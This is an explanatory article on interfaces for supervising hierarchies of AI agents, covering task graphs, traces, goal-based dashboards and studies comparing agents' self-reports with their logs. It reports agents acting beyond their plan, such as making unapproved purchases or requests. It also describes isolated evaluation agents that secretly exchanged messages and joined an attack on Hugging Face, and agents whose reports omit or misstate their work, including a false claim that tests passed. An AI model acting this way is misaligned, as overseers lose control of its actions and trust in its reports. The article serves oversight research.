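# Interfaces for supervising hierarchies of AI agents: viewing, pausing, editing and resuming their work

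## How a hierarchy of agents works and what its supervisor does

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose and carry out actions, such as opening a web page, running code or editing a file, until it has finished a task. Developers increasingly combine agents into hierarchies, in which a lead agent, the orchestrator, breaks a person's request into steps and assigns them to sub-agents. The supervisor is the person responsible for the result. A run can last for hours and contain far more actions than anyone would want to read, so the supervisor depends on an interface, software that displays the plan and progress of the work and lets a human pause, change and resume it.

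The supervisor's attention is the scarce resource in this arrangement. Supervisors may save little effort by delegating if they follow every action, but they may miss an error from the first ten minutes if they read only the final result.

### Agents, tools and delegation

An LLM by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by placing it in a loop with a set of tools, which are functions that the surrounding program can run. The program sends the model an instruction, the record of the work so far and a description of each tool. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, a short structured text that names one tool and supplies its inputs (for example, a search function and the words to search for). If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns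 an answer or the program reaches a limit on time or calls.

An agent can delegate work to another agent by calling it as a tool. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), a software framework for building agents, a sub-agent is a tool that contains its own model and tools. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) applies this pattern to a mine's operations centre. A dispatcher types a question, and the orchestrator uses written descriptions of its tools, which have names such as ask_oee_agent, to choose which to call. It then composes an answer from what they return.

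A sub-agent that has such tools can also delegate. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes the resulting tree, with the orchestrator at the root, manager agents in charge of one domain each, and workers below them. Results return by the same path. The review credits the tree with a clear chain of command and simpler accountability, which is fair for the assignment of work. But a worker's result may reach the supervisor only after a manager agent and then the orchestrator have each summarized it, and either summary can omit important details.

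One practical reason to divide work among agents is the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. *Orchestral AI* gives the example of a sub-agent that searches a project's source files and returns only its findings, so that the files never fill the parent's context. *Mozi* (2026), a system for drug discovery, also gives every worker a separate context window. It restricts which tools each worker can call, and enforces this in code because a written instruction to stay within a role may fail. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds specialisation, parallel work and the ability to keep going when a single agent fails, though it takes these advantages from earlier literature and does not test them. Cost can be another reason. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes a system in which a small orchestrator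 model hands browser work to another small model, on the reasoning that each can cope with a narrower job.

A drawback of this separation is that if a sub-agent reads forty pages and returns one paragraph, the orchestrator cannot compare the paragraph with the pages unless it has an agent read them again.

Systems also differ in whether the orchestrator can act on the outside world. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator has only two tools, Delegate and Finish, and creates each sub-agent during the run by specifying its instructions, context, tools and model. The lead agent in *Agents that Matter* (2026) also has no tools for acting on its environment. In contrast, MagenticBrain, the orchestrator in Microsoft Research's system, writes code and uses the terminal itself. This difference affects where a designer should put approval gates, where the run waits for a human to accept or reject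 a proposed action. If the orchestrator can only delegate, every side effect (a change outside the agents' own state, such as a sent email or a deleted file) must come from a sub-agent, so gates on the sub-agents' tools are enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a purchasing consultant asks for a comparison of suppliers for a client. The plan has six steps. Step A lists the suppliers. Step B finds their prices, and step C finds their delivery records. Both need the list from A, but they don't depend on each other. Step D merges the prices and delivery records into one table, so it has to wait for B and C. Step E writes a report from the table, and step F emails the report to the client.

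In a task graph, each node is a step, and an arrow from one step to another means that the second needs the first's output. For example, arrows might run from A to B and C, from both of those to D, then from D to E and from E to F. No path leads back to its own start. Computer scientists call this structure a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

The arrows determine which steps can run at the same time. *AdaptOrch* (2026) distinguishes parallel, sequential and hierarchical execution. In parallel execution, all agents start at once. In sequential execution, each agent receives the output of the steps before it. In hierarchical execution, a lead agent tracks the dependencies and reconciles conflicting results. In the supplier example, B and C can run in parallel once A has finished. *AdaptOrch* also shortens earlier outputs in sequential execution when they exceed the context window, so a long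 price list from B could reach D with some rows missing.

### One orchestrator loop, step by step

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft Research (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Its orchestrator directs a WebSurfer, which operates a browser; a Coder, which writes and runs code; and a FileSurfer, which finds and converts files. Developers can add other agents.

A plan in Magentic-UI is an ordered list. Each step has three fields: the name of an agent, a title and details. Step B of the supplier example might have "WebSurfer" as its agent, "Find prices" as its title, and as its details an instruction to look up each supplier's unit price on that supplier's own website. Nothing runs until the supervisor accepts the plan. The orchestrator then repeats the following cycle:

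1. It fills in a progress ledger, a short form with four entries. The first records whether the current step is complete and the second whether the plan needs replacing, each as a yes or no with a written reason. The third holds the next instruction and the name of the agent that should receive it. The fourth summarises the information so far.
2. If the ledger calls for a new plan, the orchestrator drafts one and asks the supervisor to approve it. The cycle then starts again.
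3. If the plan stands and the current step is complete, the orchestrator advances to the next step. After the last step it writes a final answer, and the run ends.
4. If steps remain, it sends the instruction to the named agent, waits for the result and returns to the ledger.

For example, in step B the WebSurfer visits some websites and returns a list of its actions with a screenshot of the last page. On the next round, the orchestrator might mark the step incomplete because two suppliers still lack a price, and send the WebSurfer out again. If those suppliers publish no prices, the orchestrator might call for a new plan.

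An LLM decides the yes and no entries, largely from what the sub-agents returned. Some tasks also provide an external check. In the WebGames benchmark, web pages reveal a password once an agent has succeeded. Magentic-UI kept trying until it had the password, so it replanned in 52.9% of tasks, roughly its failure rate. The other benchmarks gave no such signal, so the orchestrator had to judge for itself when to stop. The supplier example also lacks one, since no website shows when a list of suppliers is complete.

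A sub-agent in Magentic-UI can also take many actions within one step of the plan and recover from errors without going back to the orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often found agents doing more than the step described. The median plan on three of their four benchmarks had only two steps, so the plans left out much of what the agents did. They ran these tests in spring 2025 with GPT-4o and o4-mini. Newer models may well plan differently, but the gap between steps and actions comes from the system's design.

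*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which a sub-agent can stop partway through its step and return control to the orchestrator. The orchestrator may then revise the instructions and resume the same sub-agent with its history intact, start a different one, or end the attempt. No human takes part in this pause, but a supervisor watching the orchestrator would at least learn that the step had run into trouble.

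### Goals, tasks and plans that change

A goal is a state the supervisor wants to bring about, and a task is a procedure for reaching it. In the example, the goal is for the client to be able to choose a supplier based on accurate information, and the task is steps A to F.

A task can easily need to change when the goal does not. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The plan might send an agent to Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's own shop officially sells the charger. Every step can also finish without the goal being met, because Magentic-UI's loop ends when the orchestrator has marked the last step complete, with no separate test of the goal. In the Magentic-UI user study, one of the twelve participants got five of six tuna recipes, and another saw the system looking for an aquarium's ticket prices on a site other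 than the aquarium's own. Both noticed the fault but accepted the result, and the first called it "probably good enough". I doubt either fault would be acceptable in a supplier comparison that goes to a client.

He and colleagues write that centrally orchestrated systems usually plan first and then execute. A planner turns the request into a task graph, which the system then follows. This lets a supervisor inspect the whole plan before execution begins, but the planner fixes the later steps before any agent has seen the results of the earlier ones. If step A turns up sixty suppliers when the consultant expected six, steps B and C need a different approach.

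Other systems let the plan change during the run. *Mozi* starts from a minimal plan, checks the outcome after each step and replans when a step fails or yields too little information. Microsoft Research's MagenticLite, the successor to Magentic-UI, plans incrementally, which makes it easier to correct course but leaves the supervisor without a complete plan to approve at the start. Magentic-UI falls in between, because the supervisor approves a full list of steps at the start and then approves each replacement. The list cannot express branches or parallel steps, so B and C would run one after the other, and the list would not show that C depends on A and not on B.

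### What could go wrong at each step

| Step | Needs | Possible faults |
|---|---|---|
| A. List suppliers | Nothing | The agent misses a supplier, or includes a firm that has closed. |
| B. Find prices | A | The agent copies an old price, a reseller's price or a price without tax. |
| C. Find delivery records | A | The agent finds the records of another firm with a similar name, or treats a missing record as a clean one. |
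| D. Merge into a table | B and C | Two spellings of one name produce two half-empty rows, or the merge drops a supplier that appears in only one list. |
| E. Write the report | D | The text contains a figure that is not in the table, or ranks a supplier on the strength of a blank cell. |
| F. Email the client | E | The agent picks the wrong recipient or attaches an earlier draft. |

A missing supplier in step A is probably the hardest of these errors to notice, because every later step can run on the incomplete list without an error message. A wrong price in B affects D, E and F but not C, so a supervisor who catches it before the email goes out can keep the delivery records and redo only B, D and E.

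Only step F is meant to have a side effect, but other steps may have them too. An agent that cannot find a price in step B might fill in a supplier's form to request a quote, which would send a real company a message that was not in the plan. Mozannar and colleagues warn of similar behaviour, such as agents sending freedom of information requests to government agencies or buying products without approval.

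### Before, during and after the run

A correction is easy to make before the run because no agent has acted yet. Magentic-UI's orchestrator asks a question if the request seems unclear, and the supervisor can change the proposed steps in a plan editor or list the websites that the WebSurfer may visit without asking. The consultant could specify at this stage which countries count and exclude resellers' prices. Mozannar and colleagues argue, plausibly, that settling a misunderstanding at this point is much easier than repairing its consequences, but their study did not measure the difference.

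During the run, the supervisor can watch the browser, pause the agents, take over the browser directly, adjust the remaining steps and respond at approval gates, which Magentic-UI calls action guards. The orchestrator can also assign the supervisor a step, such as solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), because Magentic-UI registers the supervisor as a member of the agent team, with a written description like any sub-agent's. The description includes an instruction to try the other agents first.

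After the run, the supervisor can check the answer, read the trace (the record of messages, tool calls and results) and ask follow-up questions. A question that requires new actions starts a new round of planning. Checking after the run may be soon enough for steps A to E, but it is too late for step F because the client already has the email.

He and colleagues make a related distinction between outcome-based supervision, in which people see a final answer or at best a simple list of steps, and process-oriented supervision, in which they can examine each step's output and intervene along the way. If the report ranks the wrong supplier first, an expert reader may spot the mistake from the report alone. To find out whether it arose in B, C or D, the reader has to read the intermediate outputs, which uses up some of the time that delegation saved.

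### Developers and users

How much of that detail an interface should offer depends on who is using it. A developer debugging a system wants to know why a type of failure occurs across many runs, and can change prompts, tools or code and try again, usually with nothing at stake. A user responsible for a result has one run and one client, and needs to know whether the table is right and whether the email can be sent.

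AGDebugger, a tool that He and colleagues discuss, lets people send and edit messages between agents, including those to the orchestrator. This suits a developer testing an explanation for a failure. The purchasing consultant would hardly know which message to edit, and would benefit more from answers like the mining system's, which cite the sub-agent calls behind them.

User studies tend to obscure this difference. The study by He and colleagues recruited its thirteen participants inside an industry research laboratory, and all twelve participants in the Magentic-UI study were already somewhat familiar with agents. An interface that works for these participants may be too hard for the consultant to use.

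## Showing the workflow: lists, trees, graphs and timelines

The purchasing consultant can't correct anything until the interface shows which agents are working, what each one is doing and how their work fits together. Many people who run several agents at once have no such overview. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven terminals open, one per agent. Each terminal prints its agent's activity line by line, and nothing shows how a decision in one window affects the work in another. Adomaitis suggests learning from real-time strategy games, in which a player can see the whole map and zoom in on one unit.

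Designers can choose among at least six forms of display. These displays draw on different records, so a system can offer only the ones it keeps data for.

| Display | Data it needs | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status list | The steps of the plan and the current state of each | How far has the run got? | Which steps depend on which, and whether a completed step is correct |
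| Delegation tree | A record of which agent called which | Who is doing this work, and on whose instructions? | Steps that no agent has started, and where each result goes next |
| Task graph | The steps and the dependencies between them | What is holding up this step, and what would an error in it affect? | How an agent carries out a step, and how long it takes |
| Timeline | Start and end times of each step or call | Where did the time go, and what ran at once? | Why something took so long, and how much it matters |
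| Message log | The text of messages, tool calls and results | What exactly did this agent read, write and do? | The overall shape of the run |
| Goal hierarchy | Goals, with conditions that a program or a person can check | Has the run achieved what the supervisor wanted? | How the agents got there, and any requirement that nobody wrote down |

### The supplier comparison in three displays

Suppose the consultant opens the interface forty minutes into the run. Step A has found twelve suppliers. Web agent 2, which is responsible for prices, has divided them between two sub-agents of its own. A status list might look like this:

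| Step | Agent | Status | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. List suppliers | Web agent 1 | Complete | 9 min |
| B. Find prices | Web agent 2 | Running | 31 min so far |
| C. Find delivery records | Web agent 3 | Complete | 8 min |
| D. Merge into a table | Table agent | Waiting | |
| E. Write the report | Writing agent | Waiting | |
| F. Email the client | Email agent | Waiting | |

This display takes the least work to build, because the orchestrator already keeps the plan and judges whether the current step is complete. It shows that B is slow. But "complete" next to step A only means that the orchestrator considered the step finished, and the row would look the same if web agent 1 had missed three suppliers.

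A delegation tree of the same moment shows where inside step B the delay lies:

```
Orchestrator                              running
├── Web agent 1: list suppliers           complete
├── Web agent 2: find prices              running
│   ├── Price agent 1: suppliers 1 to 6   complete
│   └── Price agent 2: suppliers 7 to 12  running
└── Web agent 3: find delivery records    complete
```

The consultant can now ignore price agent 1 and look at price agent 2. However, steps D, E and F are missing because the orchestrator has not yet called an agent for them. The email to the client, the only step meant to have a side effect, would appear only once the email agent had started work. The tree also does not show that web agents 2 and 3 both relied on the list from web agent 1.

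A timeline draws each agent's work as a bar:

```
                  10:00     10:10     10:20     10:30     10:40
Web agent 1       =========
Web agent 2                ===============================>
  Price agent 1             ========
  Price agent 2             ==============================>
Web agent 3                ========
```

Price agent 2 has spent almost four times as long on six suppliers as price agent 1 did. It could be waiting for a slow website, or it could be filling in forms to request quotes, in which case the consultant would need to respond much sooner. The bar looks the same in both cases, so the consultant has to open the message log to find out which it is.

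The length of a bar is also a poor guide to importance. *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026), which presents a software framework for building agent systems, reports how a web-browsing agent spent its time. Scrolling made up 29% of its actions but only 11% of the time it spent acting on web pages, while clicking made up 31% of the actions and 44% of the time. A message log with one line per action would give scrolling a much larger share of its space than a timeline would. Neither display would give much space to step F, because sending an email is one quick action.

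Unlike the other three displays, the task graph shows why step D has not started. D has arrows from B and C, and only C is complete. The graph also shows which later steps a wrong price would affect. To draw it, the interface needs the full set of dependencies. Neither an ordered list like Magentic-UI's nor a plan made one step at a time can supply that at the start.

### How identifiers turn a log into a tree

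The delegation tree and the timeline can come from the same records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic record is the span, which covers one unit of work, such as a call to an agent or a tool. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, every span in a run has the same trace_id. Each span also has its own span_id, a start time, an end time and a parent_id, which holds the span_id of the operation that started it.

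With shortened identifiers, part of the supplier run might produce these spans:

| span_id | parent_id | Operation | Agent or tool | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | invoke_agent | Orchestrator | 10:00 | |
| 2 | 1 | invoke_agent | Web agent 1 | 10:00 | 10:09 |
| 3 | 1 | invoke_agent | Web agent 2 | 10:09 | |
| 4 | 3 | invoke_agent | Price agent 1 | 10:10 | 10:18 |
| 5 | 3 | invoke_agent | Price agent 2 | 10:10 | |
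| 6 | 5 | execute_tool | open_page | 10:11 | 10:12 |
| 7 | 1 | invoke_agent | Web agent 3 | 10:09 | 10:17 |

A program can build the tree from them as follows:

1. It collects every span with the same trace_id.
2. It puts the span without a parent at the root.
3. It places each remaining span under the span whose span_id matches its parent_id. Span 6 goes under span 5, which goes under span 3, which goes under span 1.
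4. It sorts the spans under each parent by start time.

On the timeline, the program draws each span from its start to its end, or to the present if the work is ongoing.

The labels in the "Operation" column come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. They define names for creating an agent, calling an agent and running a tool, and fields for the agent's name, its ID and the conversation a span belongs to. If frameworks use the same names, one interface can display agents from all of them.

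A tree built this way cannot replace the task graph. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes a trace as a directed acyclic graph of spans, but the arrows in a trace run from caller to called, while those in a task graph show dependencies. The table agent in step D needs the output of both B and C, yet its span has a single parent, the orchestrator that called it. Developers can add links between spans to record other connections, but these are optional, so an interface has to take dependencies from the plan to show them reliably.

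The tree can also be incomplete. Each call must carry the trace_id and the caller's span_id, even when it goes to an agent on another company's server. If an outside agent discards them, its work will appear as a separate run or not at all. Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring software, requires a conversation identifier on every span for its agent timeline and tells developers to give each agent a unique name. If all three web agents in the supplier run were named WebSurfer, the consultant could hardly tell the price search from the search for delivery records.

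Missing message text is a bigger gap for a supervisor. The conventions make recording messages opt-in, so software that follows the defaults can produce a complete tree with no message text. The consultant would see that price agent 2 had opened forty pages, but not what it found there. This default has a good reason, since OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information. But a supervisor who has to check an agent's work needs the text, so somebody has to turn on recording before the run starts.

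The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.41 introduced an operation for a whole workflow and separated calls to remote agents from calls within one program. Version 1.37 had renamed the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing recording software not to switch to newer versions by default, so two agents in one hierarchy may well use different names for the same field. An interface then has to translate between the names or omit some of the data.

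### Several levels of detail on one screen

Since no single display answers every question, some interfaces let the supervisor move between them. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, present a program for watching and steering many long-running agents. Its dashboard looks like a pixel-art office in which each agent has a desk. Selecting a desk opens the agent's task, its files and four views of its activity:

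- The activity feed lists events in order and gives reasoning, written output, tool requests and tool results different visual styles, so that a reader can skim for one kind.
- The overview is a timeline of what the agent spent its time on.
- The console shows only commands and code.
- The debug log lists every call to the model and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it used.

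The consultant might use the activity feed and the overview. The debug log mainly suits developers who want to know why a run was slow or expensive.

When an agent delegates work, AgentGUI draws each sub-agent as a small figure beside the main agent's desk, which the user can expand to read the sub-agent's trace. This keeps a sub-agent's forty pages of reading out of the main view. The display works for sub-agents created with the delegation tool of Hermes, an open-source agent program, and Zhao and colleagues describe their support for Anthropic's Claude agents as experimental. They don't describe a view of dependencies between tasks, so in the supplier example a user would see whether each of the three web agents was busy or idle, but not which of them step D was waiting for.

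How data are arranged seems to matter even when the data are the same. In a study of eight people, Zhao and colleagues compared AgentGUI with Hermes's own dashboard, which contained the same kinds of information. Dashboard users had to compare message timestamps to work out how long something took, while AgentGUI drew a chart. Participants answered questions about time 59 seconds faster on average with the chart. That is a sizeable gain, though looking up a duration is much easier than noticing a mistake.

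MyAG, Zhang's framework, handles deeper nesting by letting a developer wrap a complete agent system, with its own agents and workflow, as one component of a larger system. In Zhang's example, one sub-system finds and downloads a research paper, another reads it, and a system above them calls both. The left side of the dashboard shows the execution trace as a tree, in which each node is a key step, such as a call to a model or an action on a web page. The user can follow the tree down into nested systems. When the user clicks a node, a panel on the right shows its timing, the values of the variables at that point, and charts of the time and tokens used.

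The same panel contains three graphs of the system to which the selected node belongs:

- The component graph shows which agents, tools and environments exist and which can access which. For the supplier run, it would show that the email agent can reach the mail server, whether or not it has done so yet.
- The workflow graph shows the order of execution, including branches and loops. Zhang's web agent returns to its action step until a variable records that it has a result.
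- The search graph records the states that the run has passed through and any alternative paths it has tried.

Zhang compares these graphs to a program's variable declarations, its logic and its state while running. Keeping them separate prevents a common confusion between what an agent may do, what it should do next and what it has done. A loop in the workflow graph, for instance, is one arrow back to an earlier node, but each pass through the loop adds new nodes to the trace tree. A supervisor needs the tree to see how often an agent has retried a supplier's website, while a developer needs the workflow graph to see why it keeps retrying.

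Even a complete tree of calls can fail to show that one call affected another. The MyAG framework can reset a sub-system before each call or let it keep its memory between calls. If it keeps its memory, an error in the first call can affect the second, but a tree shows the two calls side by side with no link between them. Zhang tested MyAG on benchmark tasks and reports no study of people using the dashboard.

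### OrchVis: goals first, tasks on demand

The displays described so far show what agents are doing. The consultant, with a client waiting, may care more about whether the prices are usable. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes an interface that puts goals on the main screen and hides the agents' work until someone needs to see it.

Zhou gives two reasons, both from earlier research. One is that people tend to look at the outcome first and examine the steps only if it seems wrong. The other, from work on robot swarms, is that the effort of directing k groups of robots by hand grows at least in proportion to k. Zhou concludes that an orchestrator should manage the sub-agents and summarize their work, and the human should make the strategic decisions.

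OrchVis keeps goals separate from tasks and works in four stages.

1. **Agreeing on the goals.** The user describes the job in ordinary language. A parser turns the description into a hierarchy, which for a trip to San Francisco has a flight, a hotel and an itinerary at the top and more specific goals folded away beneath them. The parser also records whether goals are sequential, parallel or conditional, and attaches conditions to each goal that a program can check. The user can edit the goals and their conditions before any agent starts.
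2. **Assigning tasks.** The orchestrator builds a task graph and chooses a sub-agent for each task. It compares what the task requires with a record of every sub-agent's tools, input and output formats and past performance. OrchVis keeps this stage out of sight by default, but the user can open it and change the assignments.
3. **Tracking progress.** A verifier compares the results so far with the conditions and updates the display for each goal. Where the evidence is free text or an image, an LLM first extracts the relevant facts into a structured form.
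4. **Resolving conflicts.** When two goals clash or a result is incomplete, OrchVis flags the goals affected and opens a planning panel.

In Zhou's example of a conflict, the outbound flight clashes with an evening show. The planning panel shows the goal hierarchy in its upper layer, with the conflicting goals highlighted, and the tasks and tool calls that serve those goals in its lower layer. A user can go from a problem in the result to the work that caused it without reading the rest of the run. The panel also lists possible repairs with their predicted effects on progress, risk and cost. Meanwhile, the orchestrator pauses only the affected branches. If the user accepts a repair, OrchVis updates the plan and continues. Otherwise, it generates alternatives.

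The verifier gives each goal a pass/fail flag and a score. The score combines hard conditions, which must hold, with soft conditions, which are preferences:

S = (satisfied hard / total hard) + λ × (satisfied soft / total soft)

The number λ sets how much the preferences count. Zhou does not give a value, so this example uses λ = 0.5. For the goal of finding supplier prices, the consultant might set four hard conditions: every supplier has a price, every price comes from the supplier's own website, no price includes tax, and all prices are in one currency. The two soft conditions might be that the prices are less than a month old and that they include volume discounts.

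Now suppose one price comes from a reseller, and the prices are recent but leave out the discounts. Three of four hard conditions and one of two soft conditions hold, so S = 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0. If all four hard conditions hold and neither soft condition does, S = 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0. A progress bar based on S would look the same in both cases, even though the first set of prices could mislead the client. The separate flag is therefore necessary, presumably with the rule that a goal passes only if all its hard conditions hold.

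A smaller λ would reduce the problem. Failing one of n hard conditions lowers the score by 1/n, and satisfying every soft condition raises it by at most λ, so soft conditions cannot make up for a failure if λ is less than 1/n. λ would have to be below 0.25 with four hard conditions and below 0.05 with twenty, at which point the soft conditions would hardly affect the score.

The more serious weakness is that the conditions can be met even when the result is wrong. "Every supplier has a price" can be true of all twelve suppliers on the list even if step A missed three others. If the LLM that extracts facts from a web page misreads a price, the verifier will check the wrong number and may pass it. Hiding the tasks makes such errors harder to notice, because people who examine the steps only when a result looks wrong won't examine them when a wrong result looks plausible.

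OrchVis is a detailed design, but Zhou's paper reports no user study, so there is no evidence yet that OrchVis helps people supervise agents better. The paper lists user studies and benchmark tests as future work.

### What fails at scale

The supplier example is small enough to fit on a page. But if step A found sixty suppliers, the orchestrator might assign one sub-agent to each supplier's price and another to each delivery record. The task graph would have 120 nodes in the middle, each with an arrow into step D. If each sub-agent took fifteen actions, the message log would contain 1,800. OpenTelemetry had a similar problem when its conventions recorded each message as a separate event. According to Greptime, long conversations produced so many small events that people found them hard to search and connect, and the project changed the format.

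The usual remedy is to collapse similar nodes into one, with a label such as "118 complete, 2 failed". This shows the consultant the two failures but hides an agent that mistakenly returned a reseller's price and was counted as complete. Grouping by status separates only the errors the system already detected. An interface could also group results by content, for example by listing prices far from the median first, but then the designer has to know which differences matter for the task.

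When the orchestrator replaces one price step with sixty during the run, a program that redraws the graph to fit them will move everything else, and the consultant has to find step D again. Dropped steps may disappear, leaving no record that they were in the plan. It would probably be better to keep existing nodes in place, mark the dropped ones and highlight the new ones, even though the graph would be less tidy. OrchVis updates its goals and tasks in real time, but Zhou does not describe a way to compare the new plan with the old one.

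The hardest connections to display are those that nobody declared. Suppose web agent 3 uses a list of company websites that web agent 2 saved in a shared folder. The delivery records now depend partly on step B, but the plan has no arrow from B to C, and the delegation tree doesn't show the link either, because neither agent called the other. If one address on the list is wrong, the consultant may redo the prices and keep delivery records that belong to the wrong firm. A log of which agent read and wrote each file could reveal the dependency.

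Agents can do a great deal outside the declared structure. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

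Unlike the agents in the supplier example, these agents did not form one hierarchy under one orchestrator. But a display of their declared structure would have shown about 1,200 separate runs with no lines connecting them. Each run's tree could have been accurate about the calls within that run, yet the display would have missed that the agents were working together. A supervisor who opened one message log might have noticed contact with another agent, but would have had no particular reason to open that log and no way to tell from it how many other agents were involved.

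Drawing every connection would not have solved the problem either, since 1,200 agents can form 719,400 pairs. A count of contacts between agents that should have none would be a more useful warning, because any number above zero needs an explanation. Even the investigators could not read the logs in full. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

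## What people learn from traces and agents' reports

A supervisor who can't read a whole message log has to rely on something shorter. When agents finish, they usually write a self-report of what they did. Interfaces also offer a trace of the run, often with summaries or a diagram to help people navigate it. Either is useful only if the supervisor can tell from it whether to step in and what to change.

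### What a supervisor needs to know

Suppose price agent 2 finishes its half of step B and reports that it has collected prices for suppliers 7 to 12. Before the run moves on, the purchasing consultant needs to know six things:

| Question | Possible answer in the supplier run |
|---|---|
| What requirement is at stake? | Each price must come from the supplier's own website and exclude tax. |
| What did the agent do? | It opened the websites of six suppliers and one reseller. |
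| What is the evidence? | A saved copy of each page, with the price highlighted. |
| What did the agent assume? | The client will order 100 units, which affects the unit price. |
| What did the agent look for and not find? | A price on supplier 9's own website. |
| What can still be changed? | Steps D to F have not started, so correcting a price costs one more search. |

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people used stated requirements and assumptions to check an agent's answer, and wanted to know when it had searched for something without success. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed twelve experienced users of coding agents, who wanted to see how an agent had planned, acted and recovered from errors, and distrusted summaries that described actions without giving evidence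 for them. The survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) adds that a reviewer needs to see the proposed action and any unresolved uncertainty, and needs the authority to pause, reject or resume the work.

The last question in the table is easy to neglect when an interface already warns of likely failure. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out that two situations with the same risk of failure can differ in whether intervention would help. If supplier 9 publishes no prices, sending the agent back to the supplier's website won't help, but a supervisor can quickly correct a wrong order quantity. They tested the idea on software that decides when to intervene. Training it to predict the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure reduced its regret (the value lost compared with the best decision) from 0.51 to 0.09 in ALFWorld, a simulated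 household. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, and the software made the decisions without a human supervisor, but the same distinction applies to a person with limited time.

### How much of the log reaches the self-report

The program that runs an agent's tools writes the log, so the agent can't leave out an action or describe one that never happened. An LLM writes the self-report, which is often the part people read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers, which found that they rely on summaries and spot checks.

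Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the log these reports contain. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of them come from one product, Claude Code. The researchers sorted the actions in each session's stated plan, log and final message into types such as reading, writing and running commands, then compared the three.

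An example shows how their measures work. Suppose price agent 2 plans to read the supplier list, visit the suppliers' websites, save the prices and run a script that checks them. It reads the list, opens eight web pages and saves the prices, but never runs the script. It still mentions all four steps in its report.

| Record | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, network, write, execute |
| Log | read, network (eight times), write |
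| Self-report | read, network, write, execute |

Omission is the share of log entries that no claim in the report matches. Each claim can match only one entry, so the claim about visiting websites matches one of the eight page visits. The report's claims therefore match three of the ten entries, and omission is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

Divergence is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order:

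Divergence = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence of plan and log / number of planned steps)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of actions that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. In this example, that series is read, network, write. It contains three of the four planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so a self-report referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each report to an LLM and asked it to list the types of action that the report implied. They scored each list against the log using F1, which combines the accuracy of the list with how much of the log it covers. The average score was 0.202. Their statement that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log is based on this score, though no human reader took part.

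### Is omission a fault?

A summary has to leave things out, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, a report of that length would have an omission rate of at least 0.93, even if every claim were true. The actual median was 0.95. Similarly, a reader who correctly listed only four actions would get an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, and the median in the study was 0.14. Both results mostly reflect how short the reports were. They show that nobody could reconstruct a run from its report, but not whether the agents chose the right things to mention.

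Much of a log doesn't help a person check an answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 runs by web agents and labelled each step by whether a person would need it to verify the result. Only 25% of the steps were needed. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading homepages, failed attempts and abandoned searches. A report that mentioned exactly the needed steps would have an omission score of 0.75, even though it left out nothing that mattered. A report that listed every page visit except the one to the reseller would have a low omission score but lack the only fact the consultant needed. These were web tasks, and the share may differ for coding.

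A brief report is also weak evidence that the agent's work has problems. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The LLM could recover about as much of the log whether or not the agent had followed its plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports drifted towards the plan as execution departed from it. They calculated the share of the report's actions that appeared in order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in order in the log. A positive number means that the report resembles the plan more than the work. In the supplier example, all four reported actions are in the plan and three are in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, but the number tended to rise with divergence (correlation 0.55).

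Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the result can't be positive. Each planned step that the agent skips raises the maximum possible result. So some correlation would probably appear even if agents ignored the plan when writing their reports. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but this doesn't remove the problem. Comparing each plan and log with a report from a different session would give a better estimate of the real drift.

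### False claims of success

A supervisor should worry more about false claims in an agent's report than missing ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give the example of an agent that reported that all tests had passed, when it had searched the test files but never run them. They tried to measure how common such claims were, but the measure failed validation.

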